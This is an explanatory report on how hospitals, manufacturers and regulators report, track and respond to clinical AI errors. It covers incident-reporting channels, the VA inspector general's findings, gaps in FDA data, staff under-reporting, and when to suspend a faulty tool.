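A recall removes or corrects a product that is on the market. The company usually starts it, and FDA classifies it by the danger to patients. The corrective action in this example is to refit the right lamp. The preventive actions are to put lamps under change control and run the kit before every batch. A few months later, the quality unit should check that technicians follow the new rule, because a CAPA can otherwise end with a revised document and no change on the line.

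### Where hospitals report

| Channel | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal system | Any member of staff: suspected faults, harm and near misses | Set by the hospital |
| Patient safety organisation | The hospital, voluntarily and in confidence | None |
| FDA, from the hospital | Deaths to FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| FDA, from the manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
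| EU AI Act, from the deployer | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, to the provider first and then to authorities | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, from the provider | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, to authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

Patient safety organisations are independent US bodies that collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend them for voluntary, blinded reporting, in which hospitals share details without identifying the patient. Katten says hospitals should record incidents internally and then share them, for example when a tool makes unsafe recommendations or its performance drops significantly after an update.

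The deployer's duty under the AI Act starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The provider's duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before then. Under the Act as first passed, providers of AI medical devices report injuries mainly under device law.

The incident with the invented allergy may not trigger any of the mandatory reports. Software that only drafts notes usually isn't a medical device in the US, and it is unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU. Unless the hospital voluntarily tells its patient safety organisation, other hospitals using the same scribe might never hear about the fault.

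### What the Veterans Affairs inspector general found

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for veterans. Its staff can enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and copy the output into the health record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The leaders who introduced the chat tools hadn't coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

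For its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), the VA Office of Inspector General searched the safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI. It found none, although staff do use the tools. One internal forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, and 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared in an app were clinical.

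The reporting form had no category for AI. In 2025, the patient safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add one, but there had been no formal decision. VA also couldn't identify which records AI had helped to write, so it couldn't go back and check them for errors.

VA was piloting an AI scribe with safeguards that included testing before deployment and continuing monitoring. Staff used the chat tools for similar work, but VA didn't require the same safeguards for them because its AI leaders saw the tools as comparable to search engines. The inspectors rejected this comparison because a chat tool writes new content, such as a draft record of a visit, while a search engine finds links.

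VA's health chief accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the third in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. The patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. The centre now has a representative on the subcommittee that assesses AI. VA is also writing rules on clinical use of the chat tools, with penalties for inappropriate use. These penalties could discourage reporting, because a doctor who breaks the rules and then notices an error has a reason to keep quiet.

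### What reports to FDA contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes. Two reports were classed as deaths, but neither death appeared to be connected to the device. The reports lacked basic details more often than reports about devices in general.

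| Missing detail | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps matter more for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. FDA's categories also don't suit problems such as drift or poor performance in one group of patients. The database doesn't show how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate. A manufacturer with many reports may simply be more diligent about reporting.

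Most AI devices have no reported events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489, but they involved only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it studied.

Recalls also show what incident reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the study found no matching report in FDA's database or among safety notices from 18 European countries. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, so a hospital that waits for a recall may use a faulty tool for more than a year. The most common reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected output.

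### Why staff don't report AI errors

Staff can't report an error they haven't noticed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group, describes a simulation in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. Staff who do notice an error may not know that AI was involved, because many AI features are built into ordinary software.

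AI errors can also look like human ones. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that a man in London was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary contained a false diagnosis of diabetes. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. Someone may well have failed to check the summary, but if only that failure is recorded, anyone counting AI errors will miss what the AI made up.

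Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched Pennsylvania's database and found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the AI-related reports in his limited sample, AI had detected or helped prevent a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. Hospitals may recognise AI's help more easily than its part in an error. In one harmful case, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding.

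Regulators have a similar problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 medical device databases worldwide and found that most don't label devices that use AI, so researchers looking for reports about AI have to start with a list of products they already know. In the UK, according to Arnold & Porter, the next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices, will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale.

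### Remedies for under-reporting

The simplest remedy is a box on the report form. MedStar's form now lets staff indicate that AI may be involved, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because it depends on staff connecting the incident to AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag. It has also opened an inbox for problems that aren't safety events and brings in clinicians who understand AI to review some of the reports. Pennsylvania asks hospitals to write "AI" and the product's name in the description. None of these organisations has given figures showing that reports have increased or improved as a result.

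*From model failure to system harm* proposes a much fuller report that includes the product's version, its input and output, the user's response, what happened next and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool. These details would be very useful to investigators, but a nurse is unlikely to know most of them. Software could fill them in from the audit trail.

The software could also attach a list of every AI tool used on the patient in the previous two days, so the reporter wouldn't need to know AI was involved. But in a hospital that uses AI on most patients, most reports would have a list. If 3,000 of 5,000 reports a year had one, reviewers could look for sudden clusters around one tool or version and read a random 100 in depth to estimate how often AI contributed. A hospital could compare this with the tick box by using each in half of its wards and counting the confirmed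 AI faults.

### When stopping a tool also does harm

The clearest documented suspension of a clinical AI tool was at the University of Michigan, which paused alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in April 2020 because nurses reported that there were too many. The pause came three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at four health systems, including Michigan. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

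The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Nobody measured the model's accuracy then, or whether patients did better or worse after the pause. Michigan's earlier validation study covered ten months, according to NHLBI, the US heart and lung institute. In that study, the model flagged 183 patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics. At that rate, a pause would remove a potentially useful warning for about four patients a week, which is a moderate loss if nurses are too overwhelmed to answer the alerts.

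Other public examples are less informative. Frimley Health, an English NHS trust, stopped a planned trial of Epic's note-drafting tool that hadn't gone through its internal approval process, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). The trial hadn't begun, so nobody had to manage without the tool.

Suspending a more effective tool could lead to deaths. If a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year got the same benefit as in the CONCERN trial, about one death avoided for every 300 patients, each week without the system would result in about one additional death. The benefit at another hospital could be much smaller, but the committee should estimate it when it sets the suspension limits, because the person on call overnight won't be able to.

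The decision also depends on the kind of fault. If missing laboratory data make a warning score miss half of the cases it used to catch, the score is still useful for catching the other half. The hospital can keep it running with a notice on the screen and ask nurses to check patients more often, as long as staff don't take a low score as reassurance. The scribe that dropped allergies created a new danger, and its main benefit was saving doctors time, so the hospital was right to switch it off.

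A drug plant's decision about suspending a tool is easier when other plants can supply the medicine. If the plant makes most of the country's supply of an injectable drug, a long stoppage could leave patients untreated. In that case, the plant could inspect one urgently needed batch by hand and release it first. The 35 inspectors for that shift would need training and regular practice long before the camera failed.
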